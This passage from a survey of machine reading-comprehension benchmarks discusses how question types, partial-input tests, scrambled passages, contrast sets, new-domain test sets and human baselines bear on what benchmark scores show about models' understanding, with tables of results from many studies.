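*RPC-Bench* used models only to rewrite questions that reviewers of research papers had already asked. The reviewers had read the papers but were still seeking information, a combination that is rare in the other datasets.

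The material a model receives also affects what it can write. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* had a language model write reference replies that asked users what they meant by ambiguous questions. When the ambiguity depended on knowledge, the model received a concrete interpretation it could ask about. For questions whose ambiguity was visible in the wording, the replies amounted to generic requests for more context, and the researchers excluded these questions when they scored response quality.

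### Few questions begin with "why"

Dzendzik and colleagues counted the first words of nearly 6.8 million questions from the datasets they surveyed, leaving out cloze items. A third were yes/no questions and 22.5% began with "what". Only 2.3% began with "where", 2.1% with "when" and 1.45% with "why". Counting each distinct question once raises the figure for "why" only to 1.58%.

These totals mostly reflect the largest datasets, and some datasets differ. In CosmosQA, whose questions are about everyday events in blog posts, 34.2% of the questions begin with "why". A question can also ask for a reason without using "why", as in RACE's unfinished sentence about used tissues.

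Still, the way people build these datasets allows few answers that give reasons. About 93% of TriviaQA's answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, which rarely state a reason. Natural Questions includes a query about why Queen Elizabeth signs her name "Elizabeth R". A paragraph on royal signatures explains that the R stands for *Regina*, but the annotator marked no short answer, so a system that returns only short answers gets no credit for understanding the explanation. Workers who were trying to make a model fail wrote more "why" questions than SQuAD's workers did.

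Gardner and colleagues wanted benchmarks to go beyond questions about local predicate-argument structure, roughly who did what to whom within a sentence. Most of these datasets contain so few questions about reasons that a model could score well on them and still be poor at explaining why something in a passage happened.

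## How much of a score survives when part of the input is removed

Partial-input scores depend on the model as well as the benchmark, so the fairest comparisons between answer types come from studies that run the same test on several benchmarks.

### Withholding the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, complained that many papers introduce a benchmark without reporting how a model does when it ignores the passage or the question. They tested the Children's Book Test, CNN, Who-did-What, SQuAD and the program-written stories of bAbI. They left the design of each neural network alone and changed only the data:

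- For a passage-only run, they gave each passage a randomly chosen question but kept the original answer.
- For a question-only run, they replaced the passage. Networks that pick their answer from the passage would then have had nothing to pick, so the new passage consisted of random words with the candidate answers scattered among them. For SQuAD, the candidates were the answers to all the relevant questions, presumably those about the same paragraph.

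The table gives accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD.

| Set | Network | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated-Attention Reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Gated-Attention Reader | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
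| CNN | Gated-Attention Reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | Gated-Attention Reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On verbs and prepositions, the memory network did better without the story than with it. A network can always learn to ignore the story, so this result reflects the network, which was a weak one, as much as the items. The LSTM of Hill and colleagues is better evidence that those items don't need the story, because it did far better on verbs and gained almost nothing from the story. With the question alone, the much stronger Gated-Attention Reader kept 63% of its above-chance score on names and 72% on common nouns.

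Kaushik and Lipton also cut the stories down to their last sentence, which made little difference on names (22.8%, compared with 22.6% for the whole story). This is weak evidence, because a network that scores 22.6% with ten options has hardly learned to use a story. Some of the bAbI results have the same weakness. On one of the 20 tasks, the network scored 60% with the passage alone and 39% with both the passage and the question. On another, it scored 91% with the question alone and 93% with both, which is more informative because the full score is high.

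The Who-did-What result is more surprising, because Onishi and colleagues had removed questions until always choosing the most frequent person in the passage scored 33%, about chance. A trained network that saw only the passage still reached 52.2%. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people. If so, that would be a reason to hide names, as CNN does. On CNN, the passage-only score of 38.3% isn't far above the 30.5% that Hermann and colleagues got by always choosing the most frequent entity.

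### Why SQuAD scored so low

Kaushik and Lipton concluded from the low scores in the last row of the table that SQuAD is "unusually carefully-designed and challenging". These scores are weak evidence, because almost any span benchmark would produce them.

Most adults can answer "What causes precipitation to fall?" without reading a paragraph. But QANet could get credit only by pointing to the word "gravity" in a string of random words, where nothing around it marks it as an answer. Its score of 4.0 therefore doesn't measure whether such questions can be answered from knowledge. The passage-only score is also bound to be low, because SQuAD has between four and five questions per paragraph. Even a network that recognised every phrase someone had asked about would pick the right one only about a fifth of the time.

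In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) removed the questions from four span benchmarks in which all or nearly all questions have an answer, and got F1 scores between 6.7 and 12.0. They call the low scores unsurprising because, without a question, the model has to choose a span arbitrarily.

The scores show that a model needs both the question and the passage to do well on SQuAD, but not how it has to use them. The simple model of Weissenborn and colleagues also needed both, and it ignored word order almost entirely.

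### Keeping only the first words of the question

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, used a milder test that works better for span benchmarks. They left the passage intact and cut the question to its first one, two or four words. For a SQuAD question about when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, BiDAF was given only the word "When" and still answered "November 2014", the only date in the text.

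"What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?" applied this test to 12 datasets, using BiDAF for span and free-form answers and the Gated-Attention Reader for multiple choice. It classed an item as hard if the network scored zero when given only two words of the question and the answer was not in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The table shows seven of the datasets, scored by F1, ROUGE-L or accuracy depending on the answer type.

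| Set | Answer | Whole question | First two words | First word | Share of hard items | Score on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Span | 77.2 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 15.7% | 45.2 |
| NewsQA | Span | 56.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 | 30.0% | 40.9 |
| WikiHop | Span | 49.3 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 36.9% | 2.6 |
| NarrativeQA summaries | Free form | 43.7 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 28.2% | 39.6 |
| RACE | Four options | 42.7 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 58.8% | 23.5 |
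| MCTest | Four options | 34.3 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 62.4% | 4.3 |
| MCScript | Two options | 75.5 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 27.1% | 28.7 |

WikiHop stands out among the span datasets because BiDAF scored almost as well when the entity was removed from each query, leaving only the opening relation, such as "country_of_citizenship".

Sugawara and colleagues take the low scores on hard items as a sign that people had overestimated these networks. But part of the drop comes from how they chose the items. A network that ignores everything after the question's second word must fail every hard item, because it gives the whole question the same wrong answer it gave the shortened one. This would explain why the network scored 4.3% on MCTest, where guessing would score 25%, and 28.7% on MCScript, where guessing would score 50%. Those scores show that it made little use of the question, but they are weaker evidence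 of how hard the items are for anything else.

The researchers also labelled 30 easy and 30 hard items from each dataset by the skills a person would need. The multiple-choice items covered the widest range of skills. About a third of the RACE questions were about the text as a whole or its author, while none of the valid span questions were. Among the hard items, 77% in RACE and 73% in MCTest required information from several sentences, compared with 17% in SQuAD. The multiple-choice items were also less often flawed, except for those from science exams. In NewsQA, more than a third of the sampled questions were ambiguous, often because several spans were equally good. For example, the gold answer to a question about the name of a flight was "93", although "Flight 93" was just as good.

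Each dataset has so few items that one question can move a percentage by three to five points or more. Still, the contrast between RACE and SQuAD is large, and it complicates any ranking of answer types. By these labels, multiple-choice questions require more reading than span questions, but models can also answer more of them without the passage.

### Scrambling the passage

Sugawara and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on ten datasets, then tested it on versions of the items with one feature of the text removed at a time. The next table shows some results for two span datasets and two multiple-choice datasets.

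| What BERT received | SQuAD | HotpotQA | MCTest | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact text | 91.5 | 63.6 | 87.8 | 68.8 |
| Passage without function words such as "the" and "of" | 80.7 | 56.2 | 80.3 | 62.0 |
| Passage with its sentences in random order | 90.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 | 66.8 |
| Passage with the words of each sentence shuffled | 62.1 | 43.1 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| Passage with all its words shuffled | 35.9 | 23.6 | 47.2 | 51.7 |
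| Codes in place of words | 61.2 | 16.8 | 25.3 | 26.1 |

The last row most undermines the praise of SQuAD. The researchers replaced every word with a code made of its part of speech and a number, so "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became noun27, noun28 and noun29. A word had the same code in the question and the passage but a different one in the next item, so BERT, retrained on the coded text, could not learn what any noun meant. It still reached an F1 of 61.2, presumably by matching patterns of codes.

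On the multiple-choice sets, BERT's score fell to chance on the coded text, because the options often share too few words with the passage for BERT to match them. HotpotQA's low score was mostly due to its distractor passages. Without them, BERT scored 56.4 on the coded text.

Shuffling all the words of the passage seems to hurt span answers more. The average loss was 55.6% on the span sets and 21.3% on the multiple-choice sets. But those percentages don't allow for guessing, which props up the multiple-choice scores. Measured from the chance level, BERT kept 35% of its score on MCTest and 61% on RACE, compared with 39% on SQuAD. So the answer type alone doesn't explain the difference. (Nor was the shuffling complete on the span sets. The researchers cut the passage into pieces as long as the gold answer, to keep the answer in one piece.)

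A large drop in score can also mean that the model has never seen such text before. When the researchers trained BERT on shuffled passages too, its score on shuffled SQuAD rose from 35.9 to 68.0. They argue that a question doesn't require word order if one model answers it correctly without it, but they don't treat a model's failure as proof that word order is needed, since some other model might still succeed.

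The comparison with people used 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly on intact text. With all the words of the passage shuffled, BERT still got 75% right, but the human annotators judged only 30% solvable. The annotators had to find a reasonable justification in the text, while BERT only had to pick an option, so the gap probably exaggerates how much more BERT could get from the shuffled text than people could.

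### Which shortcuts models learn first

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) examined which shortcut a model learns when several are available. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on items that every shortcut under study could solve, then tested them on items that only one shortcut could solve.

For span answers, Shinoda and colleagues compared three shortcuts: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, and taking the only name of the right type. Both models relied most on the first sentence, on SQuAD and on Natural Questions. For multiple choice, they compared choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage and question to choosing based on a single word tied to whether an option is right. In RACE, the word most strongly tied to this is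 "and", followed by "above" and "may". Options such as "all of the above" probably explain "above". The models relied on shared words early in training and on the single word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that networks of this type can compare words from the start, but need hundreds of training steps to learn a pattern specific to one dataset.

They then mixed in items where the shortcut fails, until BERT did equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. The share of such items needed was 70% for the first-sentence shortcut, 80% for the telltale word and 90% for shared words in multiple choice. For the other two span shortcuts, at almost every proportion they tried, BERT did better on items where the shortcut works.

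These proportions may explain two earlier results on SQuAD. About 68% of its training questions have their answer outside the first sentence, close to the 70% that Shinoda and colleagues found necessary, and Ko and colleagues found no bias towards the first sentence after ordinary training. In contrast, 76% of the answers in SQuAD's development set are in the sentence most similar to the question, so few items train a model not to rely on word matching. The comparison is loose because Shinoda and colleagues used only 5,000 training items and defined similarity a little differently.

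### What a high or low score proves

If a model does well without the passage, a shortcut exists, but models that have the passage may not use it. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, go too far when they conclude from the bAbI results that models "abuse shortcuts". The network that scored 91% from the question alone and the network that had the passage were different networks trained on different data. Berzak and colleagues are more careful about RACE, saying that 22% of RoBERTa's performance "could in principle be attributed" to patterns in the questions and answers.

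The language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested keep much of their score on MNLI-style sentence pairs when the nouns are removed, so those pairs contain shortcuts. But the same models correctly label 93–98% of intact pairs written to avoid the best-known cues. They can evidently draw the inference without those cues, and an MNLI score doesn't measure how often they do.

Balepur and colleagues point out that a model given only the answer options may work out the missing question, so its score may not come from a superficial shortcut. A model that reads badly also keeps a large share of its score when the passage is removed, because the passage never helped it much.

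A low partial-input score proves even less, because a dataset can contain a shortcut that works only when a model sees the whole input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset for natural language inference, in which each sentence of a pair has an added code word. If the first sentence has A, then B in the second means that it follows from the first, F means that it contradicts the first, and D means that it does neither. If the first sentence has C or E, the same three letters are matched to the labels differently. Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees one sentence can only guess. Given both sentences, it can score 100% from the code words alone.

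Real data contain milder versions of this. On SNLI, an older dataset similar to MNLI, BERT scored 70.1% from the second sentence alone. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had been getting wrong. In one item, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying", the added noun is "camera", and the correct label is contradiction. People would see no contradiction between a crying boy and the word "camera", but BERT predicts the correct label only after the noun is added, probably because children in front of a camera are usually smiling in the training data.

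Feng and colleagues list Kaushik and Lipton's conclusion about SQuAD among their examples of this mistaken reasoning. It is a particularly good example because SQuAD's best-known shortcut is matching words between the question and the passage, which a model cannot do if either is missing.

### Contrast sets

One can catch shortcuts that need the whole input by keeping all its parts and changing the correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to test items, usually so that a different answer became correct. A contrast set is one or more edited versions of the same item. Formally, it is a sample of inputs x′ within some small distance of the original x, typically with a different answer, y′ ≠ y. In practice, the experts judged by eye what counted as a small change.

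One item comes from Quoref, a set of questions about what names and pronouns refer to. A secret agent called Matt Helm has to stop "the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who has the gadgets. The edit inserts "even though he is" before "armed", which changes the intended answer from Helm to Tung-Tze. Nearly all the words stay the same, so a model that relies on surface cues will probably repeat its old answer. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, in contrast, change the passage without changing the answer.

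Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. ROPES, in the table below, is a dataset of questions about applying a cause-and-effect relationship from a passage to a new situation.

| Set | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref (F1) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
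| ROPES (exact match) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

Consistency on ROPES is very low. If success on an original item were independent of success on its edited version, consistency would be about 0.477 × 0.325, or 15.5%. People's scores fell by 3 points on ROPES and 7 on Quoref, while the models' scores fell by 15 on each. This suggests that the edited items are somewhat harder, but not enough to explain the models' losses.

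DROP gives the clearest sign of a particular shortcut. In its questions about which of two events came first, the events tend to have happened in the order the paragraph mentions them, so a model can often answer from that order alone. The model's F1 was 47.3 after edits that changed the order of events, compared with 67.5 after edits that added a step of reasoning.

A contrast set can reveal a model's weaknesses but can't rule them out, because nobody can write every possible edit. The four models are also long out of date. The invented texts of Tighidet and colleagues are similar to contrast sets, because new names and numbers change many of the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered the great majority of those questions correctly. That suggests current models would do far better on contrast sets than those of 2020, although replacing all the names in a text is not the same as reversing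 one fact in it.

### Repeating the tests on language models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from two inference benchmarks, MNLI and ANLI, the second of which was written to fool strong models. The seven language models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–70% of their above-chance score on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Versions of RoBERTa trained for such tasks kept 72% and 24%, respectively. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 kept 68% and the 32-billion version 70%. The share that survives therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and this was true of models trained in quite different ways. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but its results come from only 400 items per task.

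They also found that damaged input pushes a model towards one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI items, up from 52%. It kept 22% of its above-chance score when measured by plain accuracy, and 49% after the researchers corrected for its preference for that label. Studies that report only accuracy may therefore understate how much a model can work out from partial input.

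Their analysis comes closer than most to showing that models use a shortcut. They picked out the MNLI items that a word-counting classifier could solve from the second sentence alone. With the nouns removed, Olmo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on these items than on the others. With only nouns and verbs left, which removes cues such as "not" and "never", it lost more on these items than on the others. GPT-4o and the other hosted models did not show this pattern on MNLI, though they did on newly written items in the same style.

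Wu and colleagues used models that could write any answer, which let them run the question-only test that Kaushik and Lipton could not run properly on SQuAD. Without the passage, small OLMo models answered only about 2–6% of SQuAD 1.1 questions and 3–9% of HotpotQA questions correctly. They scored 36–61% on BoolQ, which is no better than always answering "yes". So at least for small models, SQuAD does require the passage, as Kaushik and Lipton said. Larger models store more facts and would probably keep more of their score.

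Even when the texts are new, the gain from adding a passage doesn't measure skill at difficult reading. On *OKBench*'s questions about recent news, models with more than roughly three to four billion parameters scored nearly perfectly once they had the article.

*EpiQAL* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions about epidemiology articles, compares four kinds of input: the right article, a wrong article, no article, and the options alone. Models did worse with a wrong article than with none. A random passage can therefore mislead a model as well as leave out the information it needs, so scores may be too low in the question-only runs where Kaushik and Lipton used random passages.

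In *EpiQAL*, providing the right article raised exact match by 24 points for GPT-4.1 nano and by 20 for a DeepSeek model, but hardly at all for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini. Those two may have already known the answers, used the question to rule out options, or made poor use of the article. Models given only the options scored no better than chance, but a model that also has the question could still eliminate wrong answers. *EpiQAL* acknowledges that its tests can't isolate this effect.

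## What a benchmark score supports

Partial-input tests can reveal that a benchmark has a shortcut, but people who read a score usually want to know whether a model that got 90% understands what it reads. Concluding that it does takes four steps, and each can fail.

1. The model scored 90%, so it answered 90% of the items correctly. A bad scoring rule breaks this step, as it probably did for Gemma 3 27B's written answers on CoQA.
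2. It would get about 90% of new items made in the same way. This fails if the test has too few items, or if the model has seen them before.
3. It would do about as well on other texts and other people's questions. SQuAD has only Wikipedia paragraphs, with questions by crowdworkers who could see them.
4. It understands what it reads. This fails if a model can answer the items without understanding, or if they cover only a small part of what understanding involves.

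### New questions and new texts

A test score only estimates a model's accuracy on all possible items, because it depends partly on which items happen to be on the test. A model that would get 90% of all possible items right will usually score between 87% and 93% on a test of 500 items, and between 89.4% and 90.6% on a test of 10,000.

A benchmark score may also overstate a model's ability if the test has been in heavy use for years, because researchers keep the changes that raise the score, and some of these may suit only that test's questions. To check for this, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built a second SQuAD test in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They drew 48 other articles from the same Wikipedia list and hired crowdworkers under nearly the same conditions as for the original test. They ran over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard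 on the new questions. F1 scores on the two tests differed by only 1.5 points on average, and the newer, better models did not lose more than the older ones.

Years of competition had done little harm to SQuAD. This is less reassuring about current language models, because SQuAD's official test questions were not public, while the web text used to train a model may include the test questions of a public benchmark.

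Miller and colleagues made three more tests with the same procedure and different texts.

| Source of the passages | Average change in models' F1 | Change in people's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | −3.8 | −0.1 |
| Reddit posts | −14.0 | −2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | −17.4 | −3.0 |

The new questions may have been slightly harder, but people's scores fell by only about three points. People scored well above the best models on all three sources, although those models had matched people on Wikipedia.

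Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, changed the questions as well as the texts. They trained a separate copy of BERT on each of five datasets and tested every copy on all five. For each dataset, the next table gives the F1 scores of the copy trained on SQuAD 2.0 and the copy trained on that dataset.

| Tested on | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on the same dataset |
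|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Natural Questions | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| TriviaQA | 46.7 | 58.7 |
| NewsQA | 41.1 | 60.1 |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 33.3 |

The drop from 75.6 to 20.2 is partly due to QuAC itself, which was hard even for the model trained on it. One reason is that the researchers left out the earlier turns of its conversations. The fairer comparison is within each row, where the model trained on SQuAD scored 12 to 25 points lower than the one trained on the dataset being tested.

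Some of that loss comes from different conventions for answer length. Answers average 3 words in SQuAD and 14 in QuAC, and a three-word answer taken from inside a 14-word gold answer gets an F1 of only 0.35. Answer length can't explain much of the loss on NewsQA or Natural Questions, where answers average four words. Sen and Saffari also found that when a question shared many words with the passage, more of their models answered it correctly if it was answerable, but fewer recognised it if it was unanswerable. A model that relies on matching words will therefore do better on SQuAD than on datasets where questions and passages are worded differently.

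This BERT was small and scored below people even on SQuAD 2.0. But *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) had already reported that high-performing SQuAD models do poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. A trained model's score partly reflects what it has learned about one dataset's texts, questions and answer boundaries. Some of that doesn't help on other datasets, so a model can beat the human score on one dataset and still score below people on another.

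### Who the humans were

In the study by Miller and colleagues, the researchers took the tests themselves. Each practised on 500 SQuAD training questions and compared the results with the gold answers, and together they then answered about 1,000 questions from each test. On the original SQuAD questions they did about as well as the best models of 2020, and clearly better than the crowdworkers whose F1 of 91.2 had been the official human score. Those crowdworkers, whom the models had overtaken, had no practice or feedback.

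Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where other human scores came from. Their cases include three reading sets from SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests. In one of the three, MultiRC, the test-taker judges whether each of several candidate answers is correct.

| Set | Who answered | Pay per hour | Human score | Best model listed |
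|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Crowdworkers, majority vote of five on 100 items | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC | Four native speakers, majority vote | Not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | 2,257 crowdworkers | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

Models were scored on the whole BoolQ test set, but the human score comes from a sample of 100 questions, about 3% of the set. People answered 89 of those correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 81% to 94%, so the model's score of 92.4% is only weak evidence that it is more accurate than people.

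Low pay may have held people back on ReCoRD, as Declerck and colleagues suspect, but workers on BoolQ earned over six times as much and scored no higher, though on a different task. Faulty gold answers are a more convincing explanation. One BoolQ passage calls shower gel a "perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the gold answer is "yes" to the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. In one MultiRC item, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. Careful readers lose points on such items, while a trained model may learn patterns that predict the errors. Declerck and colleagues conclude that nobody had real evidence of superhuman reading, but also that nobody had shown people to be better.

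RACE has two human scores, 73.3% and 94.5%, which measure different things. The 73.3% is the score of crowdworkers on a sample of 500 questions. They earned $0.70 or $1.00 for a passage with five questions, and also had to label the kind of reasoning each question required. They scored 85.1% on the middle-school exams and 69.4% on the high-school ones, and Lai and colleagues could not be sure that all of them had read the longer passages carefully.

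Lai and colleagues therefore checked for themselves how many questions were unambiguous and had a correct answer. The share was 94.5%, which they report as "ceiling human performance". This is the score a hypothetical reader would get by answering every sound question correctly and every faulty one wrongly, rather than a score anyone achieved.

Whether a model outperforms people on RACE depends on which of these human figures is used. RoBERTa's 82.9% was almost 10 points above the crowdworkers, about two below the laboratory readers of Berzak and colleagues, and about 12 below the 94.5% ceiling. When Declerck and colleagues put people in 21st place on the RACE leaderboard, almost 20 points behind the best system, they must have used the crowdworkers' score, since a score 20 points above the ceiling would exceed 100%.

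### Measuring too little, or something else

The fourth step would remain even if a model beat well-prepared people on many kinds of text. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests, because nobody can observe a personality directly to check the result. They call such an abstract quality a construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

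A benchmark can test too little of reading comprehension. Most SQuAD questions, for example, can be answered from a single sentence. A benchmark can also test something besides reading comprehension, which may raise or lower scores. Knowing postal history helps with RACE's question about stamps, and a strict answer format can lower the score of a model that understood the passage. Fixing one of these faults can make the other worse. DROP's subtraction problems require a model to combine facts from several places, but they also test arithmetic.

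Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, though almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The percentages are approximate, because most papers had one main reviewer and agreement on the 46 with two reviews was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect).

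Reading comprehension can also affect scores on benchmarks meant to test other skills. GSM8K's creators attributed the difficulty of its school math word problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much each contributes, since a wrong answer could come from either.

### Saying what comprehension is

Judging whether a test covers enough of reading comprehension requires some account of what comprehension is. Gardner and colleagues, in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, postulate that a reader who can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it. They don't consider this ability necessary, since a reader could show understanding in other ways. They defend the use of questions partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Scientists can't yet describe how people extract meaning from a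 text well enough to compare a machine with them, and no formal notation captures everything a paragraph means.

Not every question about a passage is a good test of reading comprehension. If a passage mentions a country that Trump visited, asking for the country's population mostly tests geography. Gardner and colleagues prefer questions about how a paragraph's sentences fit together, what the text implies, and whether its author achieved their aim. As an example of implication, someone who reads that Bill loves Mary and that Mary has cancer should know that Bill will be sad.

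The postulate covers every suitable question, but a benchmark contains only those its writers thought to ask. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) think that this biases benchmarks badly, because question writers look for tricky questions and skip what seems obvious, even when a reader couldn't understand the text without it. They compare this to a sprinter training with whichever gym exercises look hard.

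"To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension" proposes listing what a reader should know before writing the questions. For stories, it takes four subjects from research on human readers: where things are, what happens when, how events cause one another, and why characters act as they do. In its example, Rover the dog runs outside, feels the rain, barks and runs back in. Few exams would ask about what a reader should understand from this story. The reader should know that Rover is in the house at the end and that it is still raining. The reader should also be able to explain why he went in instead of staying put: rain falls on things outside, Rover was outside, and most dogs prefer not to get rained on.

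Dunietz and colleagues tried the idea on two stories from RACE, with 201 multiple-choice questions. In one story, a man who is supposedly guiding Mr. Green to a hotel gets Mr. Green to drive him home. A question asks how the man's directions turned out, and the options differ only in who gave the directions and who wanted to go where they led, so matching words doesn't help in choosing the answer.

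XLNet, which scored 81.75% on RACE, answered 37% of these questions correctly. Guessing would have scored 15%, and two colleagues of the researchers averaged 96%. Each question also had at least one reworded version. When a question counted only if all its versions were answered correctly, XLNet's score fell to 20% and the colleagues' average to 93%.

The subject of the questions is only one possible cause of the large difference from RACE. The question writers made the wrong options from the passage's own words or from small changes to the right answer, and there were about five options per question instead of four. Ordinary RACE questions might also have been much harder for XLNet with wrong options like these. XLNet dates from 2019, and current models would probably do far better.

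*Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, by Sugawara and colleagues, bases its account on a psychological model of reading with three levels. The surface structure is the words and grammar. The textbase is the set of statements in the text, with local links between them. The situation model is the reader's overall picture of what is going on, which also draws on background knowledge.

Three questions about a short passage illustrate the levels. In the passage, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep and later goes into a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" can be answered from the surface level alone. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" requires the textbase, because the reader must connect the escape with the climbing and work out who "she" is. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" requires imagining a different situation, in which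 the princess would soon be caught.

By this account, most benchmarks don't test whether a reader has built a situation model. Even multi-hop questions test only the textbase, since a reader can link two facts without forming a picture of the whole. Dunietz and colleagues are also unimpressed by multi-hop questions, because an application needs the fact itself, however many steps of inference it takes.

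A higher-level question can still be open to shortcuts. Sugawara and colleagues point out that a reader could answer the question about the forest just by looking for a place. The question about the mother has a similar weakness, especially in their multiple-choice version. People who sneak out usually get caught if someone is awake, so common sense may be enough to answer it without the story. Sugawara and colleagues therefore want evidence that a model followed the intended steps. One way to get it is to make questions depend on each other, for example by first asking who escaped and from where.

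This is largely compatible with the postulate of Gardner and colleagues, under which it doesn't matter how a reader arrives at an answer. The apparent conflict arises mostly because a benchmark contains so few questions. A shortcut would eventually produce a wrong answer if the questions were unlimited, but it may never do so if a paragraph has only five. In that case, the only way to predict the model's answers to all the other questions is to find out how it arrived at those five answers.

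### Rating what an item demands

Rating existing items is an easier way to check coverage. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025) had three experts rate 776 statements from RACE++ questions. The experts rated how much of the passage a reader needs to judge each statement, and how far the statement's wording departs from the passage.

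Their example is a story about Mia, who bakes. The statement "Mia's specialty was a chocolate cake" repeats the words of one sentence in the story. "Mia's cake was better than the other contestants' cakes" has to be inferred from a sentence saying that she won. Nothing in the story supports "Sam wanted to learn baking from her", so a reader has to check the whole story before rejecting it.

The original questions were supposed to require the whole passage. But when the statements were taken separately, half needed only one sentence, 31% needed several, and 19% had insufficient evidence.

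Expert ratings are slow to produce, so Hwang and colleagues had eight language models attempt them. The best F1 scores, averaged over the categories, were 74.8 for the amount of text and 82.0 for a three-level rating of the wording. These scores are good enough for a first look at a large benchmark but not for labelling single items. The models sometimes judged a statement correctly and then misidentified the sentence that settled it.

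Such ratings can show that a test covers too little. They are less useful against shortcuts, because they describe the work a human reader would do. A model might accept the statement about Mia's cake only because stories about keen bakers tend to end well.

### Ranking models with a flawed test

Many people use benchmarks to find out which of two models is better, not whether either one understands anything, and a flawed test may be good enough for that. The models that Miller and colleagues tested scored 17.4 points lower on Amazon reviews than on SQuAD, but the two sets of scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other. The SQuAD scores therefore overstated how well the models would do on the reviews but ranked them in nearly the right order.

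In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021), Liu, Lee and colleagues tested whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. They trained 20 kinds of model, published between 2016 and 2020, separately on each of 32 benchmarks, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. SQuAD's ranking had a τ of 0.92 with HotpotQA's, which means that about 96% of pairs of models came out in the same order. SQuAD's τ was 0.87 with NewsQA, 0.84 with Natural Questions and 0.77 with DROP. It was 0.82 even with CNN, where a quarter of the sampled items were unanswerable or too hard for people.

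A benchmark is not valid just because it ranks models much as another does. Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark whose passages were each 150 random words. The model had to find the word whose neighbours resembled those around a blank in the question. The passages had no meaning to comprehend, but the benchmark's ranking of older networks, which had not been pretrained on large amounts of text, closely matched SQuAD's.

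For newer models such as BERT, which were pretrained on large amounts of text, the agreement disappeared, and using real Wikipedia passages did not restore it (τ = −0.19). Pretraining had made these models better at SQuAD but not at the matching task. The gibberish passages could be used to rank models only while the models differed mainly in how well they matched words.

Rankings also become unreliable when scores bunch together. On bAbI's program-written stories, nearly every approach scored either almost perfectly or close to chance, which left little to rank. ReCoRD excludes every item that one strong model could answer, so approaches weaker than that model all scored badly and their order was unreliable. For stronger approaches, ReCoRD's ranking agreed with SQuAD's.

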